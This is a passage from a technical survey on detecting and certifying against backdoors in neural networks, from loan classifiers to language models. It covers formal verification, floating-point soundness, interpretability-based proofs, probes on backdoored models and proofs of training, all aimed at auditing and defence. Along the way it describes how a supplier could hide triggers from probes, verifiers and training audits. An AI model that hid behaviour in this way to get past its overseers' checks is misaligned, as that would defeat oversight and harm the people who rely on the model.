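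None of the test sets that Ladner and colleagues describe involves a trigger shared between several inputs. However, the competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows a property to refer to several runs of the same network, which a shared trigger requires. This should make it easier to pose Pham and Sun's problem to general-purpose verifiers.

### Triggers that nobody thought to describe

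A proof about patches does not cover other triggers, such as a tinted photograph or an unusual camera angle. Snoogle only has to choose a kind of trigger that the property leaves out, so it seems the bank must already know which kind to look for.

The bank can avoid this problem by describing the forbidden result instead of the trigger, as its rule about repayments does. A proof that the network follows that rule also covers triggers nobody has invented yet.

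Some of the bank's other rules compare two applications. To rule out a trigger in the last digits of the amount, the bank could require that two applications differing only in those digits always get nearly the same score. It could not require the same decision, because even a classifier with no trigger has a cutoff between approval and refusal, and a small difference in the amount can cross it. A similar rule for addresses would expose the secret preference for one street, but it would also forbid any legitimate use of the address.

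Verifiers can already prove some properties that compare a network's outputs for different inputs. One test set in the competition includes the rule that a component of a database system must give a larger output for a larger input, and α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in that set.

This reply works less well for photographs. A rule that the network must recognise every picture of a stop sign would cover any trigger, but nobody can write a formula for the set of all such pictures. Verifiers therefore have to use substitute sets, such as all small changes to a particular photograph or all patches of a certain size, and an attacker can look for a trigger outside those sets.

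A network with no implanted behaviour may also fail a rule. The bank would then have to ask for another network or weaken the rule, and a backdoor could remain in any exception it allows.

### Real numbers and floating-point programs

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact real arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In single precision, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives the correct answer, 1. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order each time, so the same calculation can give slightly different results even on the same machine.

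Zombori and co-authors showed in 2021 that rounding errors inside a verifier's solver can lead it to approve a property the network does not have. Verifiers based on bound propagation can avoid this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

The other problem remains even if the verifier makes no mistake about real numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that the running program can behave completely differently from the network described in the proof. They built networks in which certain computing environments, rather than inputs, trigger the hidden behaviour, and every verifier they tested failed to bound what these networks did in use. Snoogle's classifier could have a correct proof and still approve bad loans once the bank ran it on its own servers.

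Rounding errors are usually tiny, so a proof with some room to spare may survive them in a network built honestly. Szász and colleagues show that this is not safe to assume when an attacker designed the network, so the certificate has to cover the program together with the environment in which it runs.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic gives valid bounds for the running program if the program performs every operation in a known order and the verifier follows the same order and precision. These bounds can be very loose, as in the example where they ran from −1 to 2. The bank would also have to stop its hardware from rearranging operations. This makes large networks slower, but it would hardly matter for the bank's loan classifier, which needs only a few thousand multiplications.

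If the order of addition can vary, sound verification is much harder. Szász and colleagues knew of no verifier that was sound in this case, although some developers had claimed theirs were. In principle, a verifier could add a margin for the worst possible rounding error. For a sum of 20 numbers, none larger than 10 in magnitude, the error in single precision is at most about 0.0002 in any order. A network that relied on huge intermediate values would need a much larger margin and would probably fail verification, as the bank would want. But the margins grow from layer to layer, and they are valid only if the hardware changes nothing except the order of addition.

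Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which allots a fixed number of digits to the fractional part of each number. Szász and colleagues point out that its rounding errors have a known limit, so it is possible to prove properties of the running program. The bank would first have to convert its classifier to this format, and the certificate would cover only the converted version.

The competition has not solved this problem either. Since 2026 its organisers have checked every counterexample with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks. They acknowledge that this software also rounds its results, so a borderline counterexample may be valid on one machine but not on another.

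### Language models

No comparable proof exists for a full-sized language model. The competition's only language problems concern classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. Another model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The proofs cover a box of such numbers around the sentence and its paraphrases, but not the model that produces the numbers. Although the classifiers were specially trained to be robust, 662 of the 1,080 properties were false. Some of the counterexamples may be combinations of numbers that no real sentence would produce.

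The largest attempts to verify a transformer from input to output involve GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first such verification of the 124-million-parameter version. They bound the effect on the model of slightly changing the numbers that represent each token. They calculate that the changes they consider, of 0.001 to 0.002, cover only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the region around a prompt contains no other prompt. Someone looking for a textual trigger therefore learns no more from the certificate than from running the model once on the original text.

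These results also fall short of a full proof. The method approximates the network by a linear function, and Zhang and colleagues estimate the error of this approximation by sampling, then multiply the estimate by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 tests. They also give a looser, guaranteed limit on the error, but the reported figures for the whole model use the estimate. On a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the method took about 45 minutes per sample and certified 41.1% of cases. A search for counterexamples showed that at most 90.9% could be true.

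*BlockCert* (2025) goes up to a model with 1.1 billion parameters, TinyLlama, but its bound depends on assumptions. It replaces each block of the model with an approximation, measures the error of each replacement on recorded inputs, and adds up the errors:

> total error ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_L

Here ε₁ is the error of the first of L blocks, ε₂ that of the second, and so on. The formula holds only if no block magnifies the errors that reach it. The paper can't prove this for real transformers, so it assumes it. It also claims no guarantee for all possible inputs. A backdoor could be active only on inputs outside the recorded set, where the measured errors may not apply.

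A proof about tokens would have to cover every prompt up to some length. There are far too many to check one by one, so the verifier would have to check huge groups of them at once. It could enclose the numbers that represent all the tokens in one large region, but bounds over a region that large would probably be too loose to prove anything. A proof about the first token of a reply also does not extend to the rest of it.

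Verification is more practical when the model's decision has only a few possible results and the set of prompts is small. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proves several properties of a mechanism that handles quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2. The proofs cover 1,280 specified prompts. To make them possible, the researchers first replaced the mechanism with a short symbolic program and adjusted the rest of the model around it. The paper states that this does not verify the original GPT-2.

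## Certifying behaviour from an explanation of the mechanism

General-purpose verifiers make no use of what the parts of a network are for, and their bounds are often too loose to be useful in large networks. Suppose the bank's auditors had worked out how the loan classifier reaches its decisions. They could then split its score for an application x into a part they understand and a remainder:

> f(x) = g(x) + r(x)

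The classifier approves an application if f(x) is above zero, and g is a simple formula in income and debts. The auditors prove that g is at most −3 for every application in which the yearly repayments exceed the applicant's income, and that the remainder r always lies between −2 and 2. The score for these applications is therefore at most −1, so the classifier refuses them all. The auditors do not have to understand r, because even if it contains Snoogle's backdoor, it can add at most 2 points, too little to get a forbidden loan approved. But if the lowest upper bound they can prove for r is 4, the proof fails, even if r never exceeds 0.1.

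This approach draws a conclusion about a network's function from an explanation based on its structure. The Alignment Research Center, which published Christiano and colleagues' backdoor game, has described its research as an attempt to combine formal verification with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour.

### The largest of four numbers

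In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried the idea on a toy problem. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has a single attention layer and about 8,300 weights. The models differ only in the random numbers used in training, and on average they are right 99.92% of the time.

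The networks all work in much the same way. The attention layer divides its attention among the four numbers and copies them to the output in proportion. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates. For 10, 20, 62 and 63, about 77% of the attention goes to 63. If the other three numbers are all 62, 63 still gets about 53%. Copying is less reliable for numbers up to about 6, but only 2,401 of the 16.8 million possible sequences contain no number above 6.

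Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all the sequences. Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a program, given any weights, never returns a figure above the model's true accuracy. The second is a run of that program on the actual weights. They measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

The longest proof runs the model on every sequence. A much shorter proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. If the model is right on certain simple sequences, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be right on the more varied sequences made from the same numbers. The shortest proofs use the whole explanation, including the finding that the attention a number receives hardly depends on which number comes last. They assume worst-case values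 for everything the explanation leaves out.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Simple sequences only | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Full explanation, without the averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging step shows how an explanation can tighten a bound. Suppose a proof needs the lowest possible value of y + (z − y), where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between −0.1 and 0.1. The true answer is −0.1. Minimising the two terms separately gives 0 + (−10.1) = −10.1, because this sets y to 0 in one term and 10 in the other. If the prover knows that the second term depends mainly on y, they can move its average over z, which is −y, into the first term. The terms become 0 and z, whose separate minima add up to the true answer, −0.1.

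Proofs of the same length also gave tighter bounds for models that fitted the explanation better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism. An explanation that leaves out something important leads to a weak bound or a long proof.

A high proved accuracy does not rule out a backdoor. A proved accuracy of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 sequences unaccounted for, and one of them could be a trigger. In this case, a computer can easily test those sequences one by one, because the proof also establishes which sequences the model gets right. For a language model, 4.7% of all possible prompts would be far too many to test.

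### Small errors through many layers

The models calculate attention by multiplying several matrices. Gross and colleagues could approximate each matrix by its strongest pattern with only a small error. But when they assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed essentially nothing. Multiplying the matrices out in full avoids this but makes the proof longer. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, studying a network further would not always yield a shorter proof.

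The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general recipe for turning an automatically generated explanation into a proof. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it describes the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. If ε is the limit on the explanation's error after each layer, then

> ε(this layer) ≤ K · ε(previous layer) + new error

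K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If each of ten layers could double the error it receives and add 0.01 of its own, the final error bound would be about 10, a thousand times the error a single layer adds. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the recipe gave useful bounds for single MLP layers (which process each token separately) but not for the whole model.

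Part of the error arises because several features affect the same unit at once. Penalising this overlap while training the crosscoder raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder still reconstructed the activations almost as accurately. The same paper cites a 2025 result on networks trained to perform mathematical group operations, where a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound without a longer proof. Better explanations can therefore still help, but that result also concerns small networks.

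*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* tackles the remainder one layer at a time. Interpretability researchers often replace a layer of a language model with a more readable stand-in, such as a sparse autoencoder, and explain the stand-in instead. A verifier can bound the difference between the two:

> |layer(h) − stand-in(h)| ≤ δ, for every h in a region around a sentence and its paraphrases

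In GPT-2, δ was below 1 for an early layer, about as large as the changes that paraphrasing causes, and it grew in later layers. Retraining one stand-in to make it easier to verify cut the bound by about 90%. Joining the layers into one proof would require each layer's outputs to stay inside the region that the next layer's proof covers. At the layer with the retrained stand-in, that region was still about five times too small.

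The paper also shows how an unproved stand-in can mislead an auditor. For a sentence about cultivating a pathogen, the strongest features concerned pathogens, but after a slight paraphrase they concerned workplace culture. An auditor who relied on them would have let the paraphrased request through. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases.

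Another approach is to find a small part of the network that provably gives the same answers as the whole. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for image models over continuous regions of inputs. An auditor could then verify the smaller part instead of the whole network, but the result would apply only within those regions.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Where nobody can bound the remainder, it may be possible to estimate how often the model does something forbidden. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers. For each of eight kinds of random text, they chose tokens that the model predicts next with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running the models on 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method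 could use only the equivalent of 65,536 runs, so simple sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the rare token more likely, and corrects for this with a weight:

> probability = average over inputs drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x) if the token appears, otherwise 0]

Here p(x) is the original probability of the input x. If an input is a thousand times as likely under q as under p, each success on it counts as a thousandth of a success.

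The other approach, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability of a token without finding any input that produces it. The better of its two versions splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and assumes that they are independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, so 65,536 runs give 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the token.

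Importance sampling was more accurate than this version of extrapolation, and both beat simple sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the token, so it would estimate the probability as zero for a backdoor whose trigger no efficient search can find. Wu and Hilton illustrate how to estimate a probability without finding such inputs, using a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

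A planted backdoor is a harder case, because a trigger of eight particular tokens would be far rarer in uniformly random text than anything in these experiments. Snoogle could also design the model so that the two parts of the activations look independent on ordinary inputs and work together only when the trigger is present. The estimate would then be wrong in the case the bank needed it for. The experiments also covered only single output tokens and inputs whose tokens were chosen independently.

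Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. They start from the distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes the mean, the variance and further statistics that describe how the distribution differs from a bell curve. They tested the method on networks with random weights and 256 units per layer. For networks with four layers, using about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times, they estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30%. They also proved that, at a fixed depth, the method beats sampling once a network is wide enough. With eight layers of 256 units, however, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

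A network that Snoogle has trained is not random. Wu and colleagues list the cases of trained and adversarially chosen networks as open problems, and expect that solving them will require a record of the training or of how the adversary chose the weights. The supplier could provide such a record, but would have a strong motive to falsify it if it were dishonest.

Even very small trained networks are hard to understand completely. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The largest that its researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, and they have failed to fully understand one with 432. In an August 2026 talk, Hilton proposed the more modest goal of estimating such models' error without test inputs, at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation. He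 said even this was surprisingly difficult. The transformers that find the largest of four numbers are bigger, but Gross and colleagues did not need to understand every weight, because their proofs could make worst-case assumptions about the rest.

### Ordinary answers for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection uses an explanation to check individual decisions while the model is in use:

1. Collect ordinary inputs that the user trusts.
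2. Work out which internal parts of the model produce its answers on them.
3. When a new input arrives, check whether the same parts account for the answer. If they do not, flag it.

The classifier might approve most loans because of units that respond to income and debts. If it approved a doctored application because of a unit that responds to the last digits of the amount, the monitor would flag the approval, even though approval is an ordinary answer. The bank would not need to know the trigger. Christiano and colleagues' check on decision trees, which flags an input that passes through unusually many tests, is a simple version of this idea that has a proof.

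Honest but unusual customers would also cause alarms. A more serious difficulty is that a backdoor may use the same parts of the network as normal behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers added harmless backdoors. Certain trigger words make the models continue an English prompt in French or German. The paper cites earlier work which found that the triggers take over the model's existing language components instead of using a separate circuit. A monitor that checked only the later layers might therefore detect just the normal components for writing French. To detect anything unusual, it would have to trace what had activated them.

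There is little evidence yet on how well such monitors work. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports initial findings that features interact significantly in sleeper agents, the kind of backdoored language model that Hubinger and co-authors built. The paper also suggests that monitoring would be easier if one feature dominated each unit. Christiano and colleagues' limit on efficient defences also applies to these monitors, although a monitor could still work for particular kinds of network.

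### What probes find in backdoored models

If an auditor already knows a trigger, its presence is often easy to see in the activations. A linear probe computes

> score = w · h(x) + b

where h(x) is the list of activations for input x. The auditor adjusts the numbers w and b on labelled examples until inputs with the trigger get high scores and others get low ones. In TrojAI, Reese and colleagues report, linear probes reached a median best ROC-AUC of 0.993. The mean was 0.998 or 0.865, depending on how the target response was placed in the training data, so a choice that belongs to the attacker can make a probe much less reliable.

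Antoun and colleagues asked whether the features that reveal a trigger also cause the behaviour. They trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon models with one and eight billion parameters and looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary requests for translation or on random training text. Without the translation requests, a feature that represented French could have been mistaken for a trigger detector. They then tested whether removing these features from prompts with the trigger stopped the model from switching language, and whether strengthening them in clean prompts made it switch.

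They scored detection by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of triggers caught and has a maximum of 1. In a middle layer of the larger model, two autoencoder designs both produced features with a perfect F1 for the French trigger. With one design, strengthening a feature made up to 89% of clean prompts continue in French, and removing features cut the switching rate by up to 79 percentage points. With the other design, the maximums were 2% and 6 points, so a feature that detects a trigger perfectly may be almost useless for repairing the model.

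Detection also depended on knowing the trigger beforehand. For these results, the researchers added the trigger to the autoencoders' training text so that it appeared in about 1% of the examples, which an auditor who does not know the trigger cannot do. When it appeared in about 0.02%, the median F1 for the first design fell from 1.00 to 0.32, although the best feature still reached 0.95.

In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues found more effective ways to control a backdoor. Disabling about 3% of a model's attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers, cut the attack success rate by more than 90%. Changing a single internal representation could suppress the backdoor almost completely or activate it on inputs without the trigger. These interventions could help repair a known backdoor.

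For a probe to serve as a certificate, somebody would have to prove the following:

> For every input x in X, if the model's output is forbidden, then w · h(x) + b > 0.

The bank could then block every input with a positive score and be certain that no forbidden output got through. A high ROC-AUC does not establish this, because it describes only the triggers in the test. A different trigger may leave a different mark, or none in the direction w. Antoun and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the French trigger's signal in Gaperon passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes miss, though it is strong enough to change the output language. A supplier who expected a probe could also train the model to keep the probe's score low, as Khilar did with a weight-based measure.

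For a small network, a verifier could try to prove the property directly, since a linear probe adds only one more weighted sum to the computation. Proving this might be easier than proving that the model never produces a forbidden output, because the bank could accept some false alarms.

### Requirements for a joint analysis

An explanation can support a certificate only if it meets four requirements:

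- The explained part and the remainder together make up the whole network.
- There is a proved limit on what the remainder can do.
- The limit holds for every input in X, including inputs unlike any that the researchers studied.
- The proof applies to the model that the bank actually runs.

The first requirement can be met by defining the remainder as whatever the explanation leaves out, but then the limit has to cover everything the researchers missed. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that even an accurate stand-in may have no feature for some unsafe behaviour. This is a particular danger with backdoors, because ordinary text gives an autoencoder no examples from which to learn a feature that only the trigger activates. If the limit on the remainder is derived from the same text, both the explanation and the limit will miss the backdoor.

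The table compares how far four projects have met the first three requirements.

| Project | Size of model | Whole network | Limit on the remainder | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | 8,300 weights | Yes | Proved | All 16.8 million |
| *Interactions between crosscoder features* | 33 million | Yes | Useful only for single layers | A dataset |
| *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* | GPT-2, 124 million | No, one layer at a time | Proved for each layer | Regions around sentences |
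| *BlockCert* | 1.1 billion | Yes | Depends on assumptions | Recorded inputs |

Only the smallest models meet all three requirements, and even for these the shortest proofs guarantee much less than the models' true accuracy. Gross and colleagues also allowed for the difference between exact and floating-point arithmetic, which is part of the fourth requirement, but they did not have to deal with a supplier's compiler or with servers that rearrange calculations. A bank that relied on a proof like those in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* would have to run the modified model.

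The bank's loan classifier is about as small as the transformers that find the largest of four numbers, so an explanation of its mechanism might well lead to a proof. But ordinary verifiers can probably handle a network of that size without an explanation. Explanations are needed most for language models, where neither approach has yet produced a proof that covers the whole model and all prompts. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests designing language models and their readable stand-ins for verification from the start. The bank could ask an honest supplier to do this, but could not do it itself with a finished model.

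## Evidence about how a model was made and which copy is running

A bank that cannot prove what Snoogle's finished classifier does might still check how Snoogle made it. If the agreed program, run on the agreed data, produced exactly these weights, then Snoogle added nothing during training and did not edit the file afterwards. The bank can't establish this from the weights alone. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) notes fundamental limits on inferring whether particular records were used in training. Snoogle therefore has to produce the evidence while it trains.

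### Re-running parts of the training

In 2021, Jia and co-authors proposed proof-of-learning, a way for people who trained a model to show that it is theirs. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals. A verifier picks some of these checkpoints, repeats the training from each one to the next, and compares the results. The scheme only had to stop cheats who spend less computing power than the original training took, but Snoogle might be willing to spend more. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set the harder goal of stopping any trainer with a feasible amount of computing power from passing off a false dataset as the real one. Their protocol has six steps:

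1. The trainer computes a hash of every training example, a short code that changes completely if the example changes at all. Hashing these codes together with a number r, which the trainer picks, gives a seed: s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r).
2. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. The trainer runs the training and saves checkpoints.
3. The trainer gives the verifier the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints.
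4. The verifier recomputes the seed from the data and checks the starting weights and the order.
5. The verifier runs cheap tests on every segment between two checkpoints.
6. The verifier re-runs a few segments, chosen at random or because they looked suspicious, and compares the resulting weights with the reported ones.

The seed prevents a simple forgery. Without it, Snoogle could train on poisoned data, then present a clean dataset and a false training history whose "random" starting weights were already almost the final ones. Because of the seed, changing a single record changes the starting weights and the order of all the data, so Snoogle can't work backwards from the weights it wants.

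The main cheap test relies on the fact that a model briefly memorises what it has just seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues measure

> memorisation = average error of W on held-out data − error of W on d

In a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, this was highest at the checkpoint immediately after the segment that contained the example. Fake checkpoints made by blending the weights of two real ones did not show this pattern. When run on 1% of the examples, the new tests took about 1.3% as much computation as the training.

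This test can't reveal undeclared data, because the verifier has no copy to test. Re-running the segment can reveal it, but the smallest addition in the experiments was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. The 250 documents that were enough to poison Souly and colleagues' largest model total about 420,000 tokens, a sixtieth of that amount. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't yet detect inserted backdoors or small edits to the weights. The protocol also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance.

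### Making two machines agree

Step 6 can't demand identical weights, because rounding differs between processors. Choi and colleagues therefore accept a segment if the relative error is small:

> error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − V‖ + ‖W − V‖)

V is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W is the reported checkpoint at the end, and Ŵ is the verifier's result. If both runs move the weights by 10 units and end 0.3 apart, the error is 3%. Any tolerance for error allows some cheating, and other researchers have used that tolerance to forge proofs of learning.

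*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the need for a tolerance. The trainer calculates with extra digits and rounds the result of each layer, which erases most of the tiny differences between machines. But if one machine gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to a whole number gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

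With this log, three types of graphics processor produced exactly the same weights for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the log took about 20 megabytes per training step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights.

Exact agreement also makes disputes easy to settle. The trainer and the auditor each hash their checkpoints, then hash the hashes in pairs until a single hash remains. If their final hashes match, so do all the checkpoints. Otherwise, they compare hashes from earlier rounds to find the first checkpoint that differs, which takes 16 comparisons for 65,536 checkpoints. A court would then only have to repeat the training between that checkpoint and the one before it. However, the auditor first has to repeat the entire training,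 and a bank that hired Snoogle for its computing power can't afford to do that itself. *Verde* (2025) has several suppliers train the same model, which at least doubles the total cost, and resolves their disagreements in a similar way.

Verde also uses a library of operations that give the same result, bit for bit, on different hardware. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at Gensyn, the company that developed the library, used it to train a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step, so that anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and compare the results.

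Training took 29.5 days on 48 graphics processors. Optimised standard software was about five times as fast on the same machines. Donaghy and colleagues therefore trained their model on only about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model used, and it does worse on standard tests.

They argue that their method makes it possible for the first time to detect backdoors implanted with undisclosed data, but it can do so only in the steps that somebody replays. The reported speed and duration of training imply roughly 86,000 steps, so 10,000 random replays would have about a 12% chance of including any particular one. Each step used 4.7 million tokens, more than ten times as many as the 250 poisoned documents contain, so a single step could include all of them. If a backdoor implanted in one step survived the rest of the training, auditors would need to replay nearly every step to be confident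 of finding it.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) shift the work to the trainer. A program on the trainer's machines keeps a signed record of every update and replays a random 1% of them. To link the updates with little overhead, it multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed narrow matrix and stores the result as a sketch of the weights. An edit that leaves the sketch unchanged has to alter many weights at once. On a model with two billion parameters, the method increased training time by at most 19%.

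Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of any meaningful poisoning, but their simulated attacks were spread evenly over training. If Snoogle slipped 250 documents into 250 different updates, replaying 1% of the updates would have a 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of catching at least one. If all the documents were in one update, the chance would be 1%. The practical version also assumes that the trainer can't forge or modify the recording program. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code to protect it, but this is still a strong assumption because Snoogle would control the machine it runs on.

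### Proofs that keep the model secret

All these methods except the last require Snoogle to show its data and weights to someone. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Snoogle first publishes a commitment to its weights, a code that ties Snoogle to them without revealing them. It can then prove statements about the weights that match this code. The proof is slow to produce but quick to check.

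*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of proof. A proof of inference shows that the committed model produced a given output from a given input. A proof of training shows that every update followed from the committed data and weights. The third kind shows that the training or the finished model has one particular property, without covering every calculation.

Training is much harder to prove than inference because it takes many steps, each depending on the last. Kaizen (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) can prove the training of a simplified image classifier with 10 million parameters. Srivastava and colleagues say it takes 22 minutes per training step, while Liang, Guo and colleagues say about 15 in *zkLLMPoT* (2026). Even at 15 minutes, a run of 78,000 steps would take more than two years to prove. Liu and Sharma cite another system that needs less than a second per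 update for 10 million parameters, which would cut this to less than a day. But the largest current language models have thousands of times as many parameters.

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by not proving the training at all:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text or how often it refuses harmful requests.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts.
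4. The trainer proves the committed model's score on them.

The order matters because a trainer who knew the texts in advance could adapt the model to them. For texts of 512 tokens, the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover only the models' main operations, so a full proof would take longer.

The method shows only how the finished model does on a test, although its name refers to a proof of training. A backdoored model can have a valid proof of an excellent score if none of the auditor's texts contains the trigger. The bank would learn roughly what it could from black-box tests, with the extra assurance that Snoogle had used the same weights for all of them.

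*Certified but Private* (2026) is more useful against backdoors because it combines zero-knowledge proofs with formal verification. A supplier can prove that a verifier's bounds hold for a network that the buyer never sees. In principle, Snoogle could use this to prove that its classifier follows the bank's rule about repayments without revealing the weights. The proof took 45 seconds for a digit classifier with three layers of 20 units. Nearly all of that time went on the cryptography, as calculating the bounds took about 0.01 seconds.

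### Faithful training on poisoned data

Suppose Snoogle proves beyond doubt that it ran the agreed training program on a committed set of loan records. If training on those records makes the classifier approve loans for amounts ending in 37, the proof is still valid. A proof of training rules out undeclared data, but somebody still has to examine the declared data, which is as hard as any other data audit.

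ZkAudit, a system described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), helps when the data are confidential. The supplier commits to the data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later check properties of the model or the data by asking for the result of any calculation they choose, but they have to know what to ask for. For example, the bank could ask how many records came from a particular broker and compare the answer with the number of poisoned records that its voting defence can withstand.

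One kind of proof does limit the effect of poison. In differentially private training, the program restricts how much each example can change the weights and then adds random noise. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes proofs that a trainer carried out both operations at every step. In the simplest form of the guarantee, changing k records can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most

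> e^(kε)

where a smaller ε means more noise. Suppose ε is 0.5 and honest training would produce a classifier that approves amounts ending in 37 with a probability of one in a million. Ten poisoned records could raise this to at most about 150 in a million. With 250 records, the limit is far above 1 and guarantees nothing. The proofs are also expensive. Liang and colleagues cite around 100 hours for a model trained on small photographs.

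### Who chose the random numbers?

Since control over the random numbers can be enough to plant a backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues require any proof of training to cover them too, and they suggest three ways to do it:

- The bank supplies the random numbers itself.
- Snoogle proves that it drew them correctly.
- Several servers generate them jointly, by a procedure that works as long as at least one server is honest.

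Choi and colleagues' seed offers a fourth way, since a fixed public program turns it into all the starting weights. Snoogle can try many seeds, because it chooses r, which has about four billion possible values, and can also get a new seed by adding a harmless record. This would let it find a coincidence that occurs once in a billion attempts. But the known white-box backdoors need a pattern across a long list of numbers, which would practically never arise by chance.

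The rounding log gives the trainer another small choice. Srivastava and colleagues found that the auditor had to copy about 25 rounding decisions per step for the image classifier. They argue that the trainer could produce only a limited set of models by altering these decisions, but there are about two million such decisions over 100 passes through the data. Their better argument is that every model in the set is still trained on the correct data, and that rounding differences change a model much less than reordering its data does. They leave open what a trainer could achieve by choosing the rounding maliciously.

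### Matching the certificate to the running model

In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) point out that a supplier can have one model audited and deploy another. If the bank runs the classifier itself, it can rule this out by hashing the model file and comparing the result with the hash in the certificate.

A digital signature also shows who approved the file. OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source software security, publishes a specification for signing models. A large model usually consists of many files, so the signer lists a hash for each and signs the list. Anyone with the signer's public key can then detect a changed, missing or added file. But a valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor, because Snoogle can sign a backdoored model too.

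A bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as the base model, the data, the training code and the amount of computation. Software companies already use such lists, and a buyer can sometimes check one by rebuilding the program from the listed parts and comparing the result. Ordinary training doesn't give the same weights twice, so a buyer can't check a model's list this way and has only the supplier's word for it unless other evidence supports it.

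Hardware attestation can provide that support. Aguirre and Millet, of the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security, used the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. When the machine starts, the chip records hashes of its firmware and important system files. After a fine-tuning run, it signs a statement that links these hashes to the code, the data and the final weights. Changing the software on the machine would change the recorded hashes.

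Aguirre and Millet claim that a verifier can use this to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. That claim is too strong, because the statement can show that Snoogle used the declared data but not that the data were harmless. They acknowledge that the project doesn't address poisoned data or models. Their demonstration also covers only fine-tuning, so a backdoor in the base model would not appear in the record.

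Attestation also requires trust in the hardware. Some graphics processors can run programs in a protected area and sign statements about those programs with a secret key. Srivastava and colleagues warn that if an attacker extracts the key from even one such processor, clients lose all their guarantees.

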